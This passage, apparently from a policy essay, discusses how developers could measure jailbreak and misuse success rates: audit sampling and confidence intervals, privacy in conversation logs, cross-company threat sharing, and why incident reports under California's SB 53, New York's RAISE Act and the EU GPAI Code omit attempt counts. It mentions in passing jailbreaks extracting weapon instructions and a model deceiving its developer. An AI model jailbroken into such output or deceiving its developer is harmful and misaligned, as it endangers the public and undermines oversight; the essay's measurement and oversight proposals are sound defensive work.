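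Forecasts for rare types of attacker will be hard to test. If the audit finds ten experts and six succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. The developer might have to combine several months of data, and the system would probably change in that time.

### Privacy and access for researchers

Most of these records are private conversations, and the most useful ones could identify people. *Clio* describes one compromise, in which Anthropic's tool reports only patterns across many conversations for general research but lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts for safety investigations. Even then, the tool excludes some customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. Unless those customers keep comparable logs themselves, attackers among their users belong in the missing share ε.

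Publishing only totals protects privacy but can hide the attackers who matter most. If a developer suppresses any group with fewer than 50 campaigns, its report will include casual attackers but may leave out experts. An outside evaluator could instead check the audit on the developer's systems and publish rates and intervals without publishing any conversations. The evaluator would need access to a random sample of unflagged traffic, because a developer who chose the sample could leave out its worst failures.

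Linking attackers across companies is harder still. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it covers only risks to national security and public safety. The companies could use it to warn one another about a dangerous group, but estimating how often attackers switch models after a refusal would also require data on ordinary attackers and failed attempts.

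### Why incident reports aren't enough

Laws on frontier AI now require developers to report some incidents, but mainly to alert the authorities to danger. Under California's *SB 53* (2025), most reportable incidents involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. One category, a model deceiving its developer, requires only increased risk. If someone jailbreaks a model and gets complete instructions for a weapon but never uses them, the developer doesn't have to report it as an incident.

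California's reporting form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to cover how many people tried the same attack, how many accounts they used or how often they failed. The reports are exempt from public records requests, though the state must publish anonymised totals each year from January 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect that month, specifies the same four items, according to IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher.

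These reports can't provide an attack success rate because they don't include the number of attempts. Three incidents might result from a hundred attempts or a million. The reports also don't include every success, because a successful attack may do too little harm to qualify.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose AI to comply with EU law. Under the Code, developers should follow a serious incident with a report on the chain of events, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as data on near misses, which are situations that could have become serious incidents but didn't. These reports could reveal some failed or harmless attacks, but only those connected to an incident that did happen, so they wouldn't give a total for all attempts.

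Developers can't reconstruct that total later if they didn't keep the records. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, acknowledges that information leading up to an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a developer notices the incident. A regulator who wanted success rates could require developers to sample their traffic continuously and report estimated attempts and successes by attacker type, along with the number of conversations audited. Those figures would be useful even in a year with no reportable incidents.
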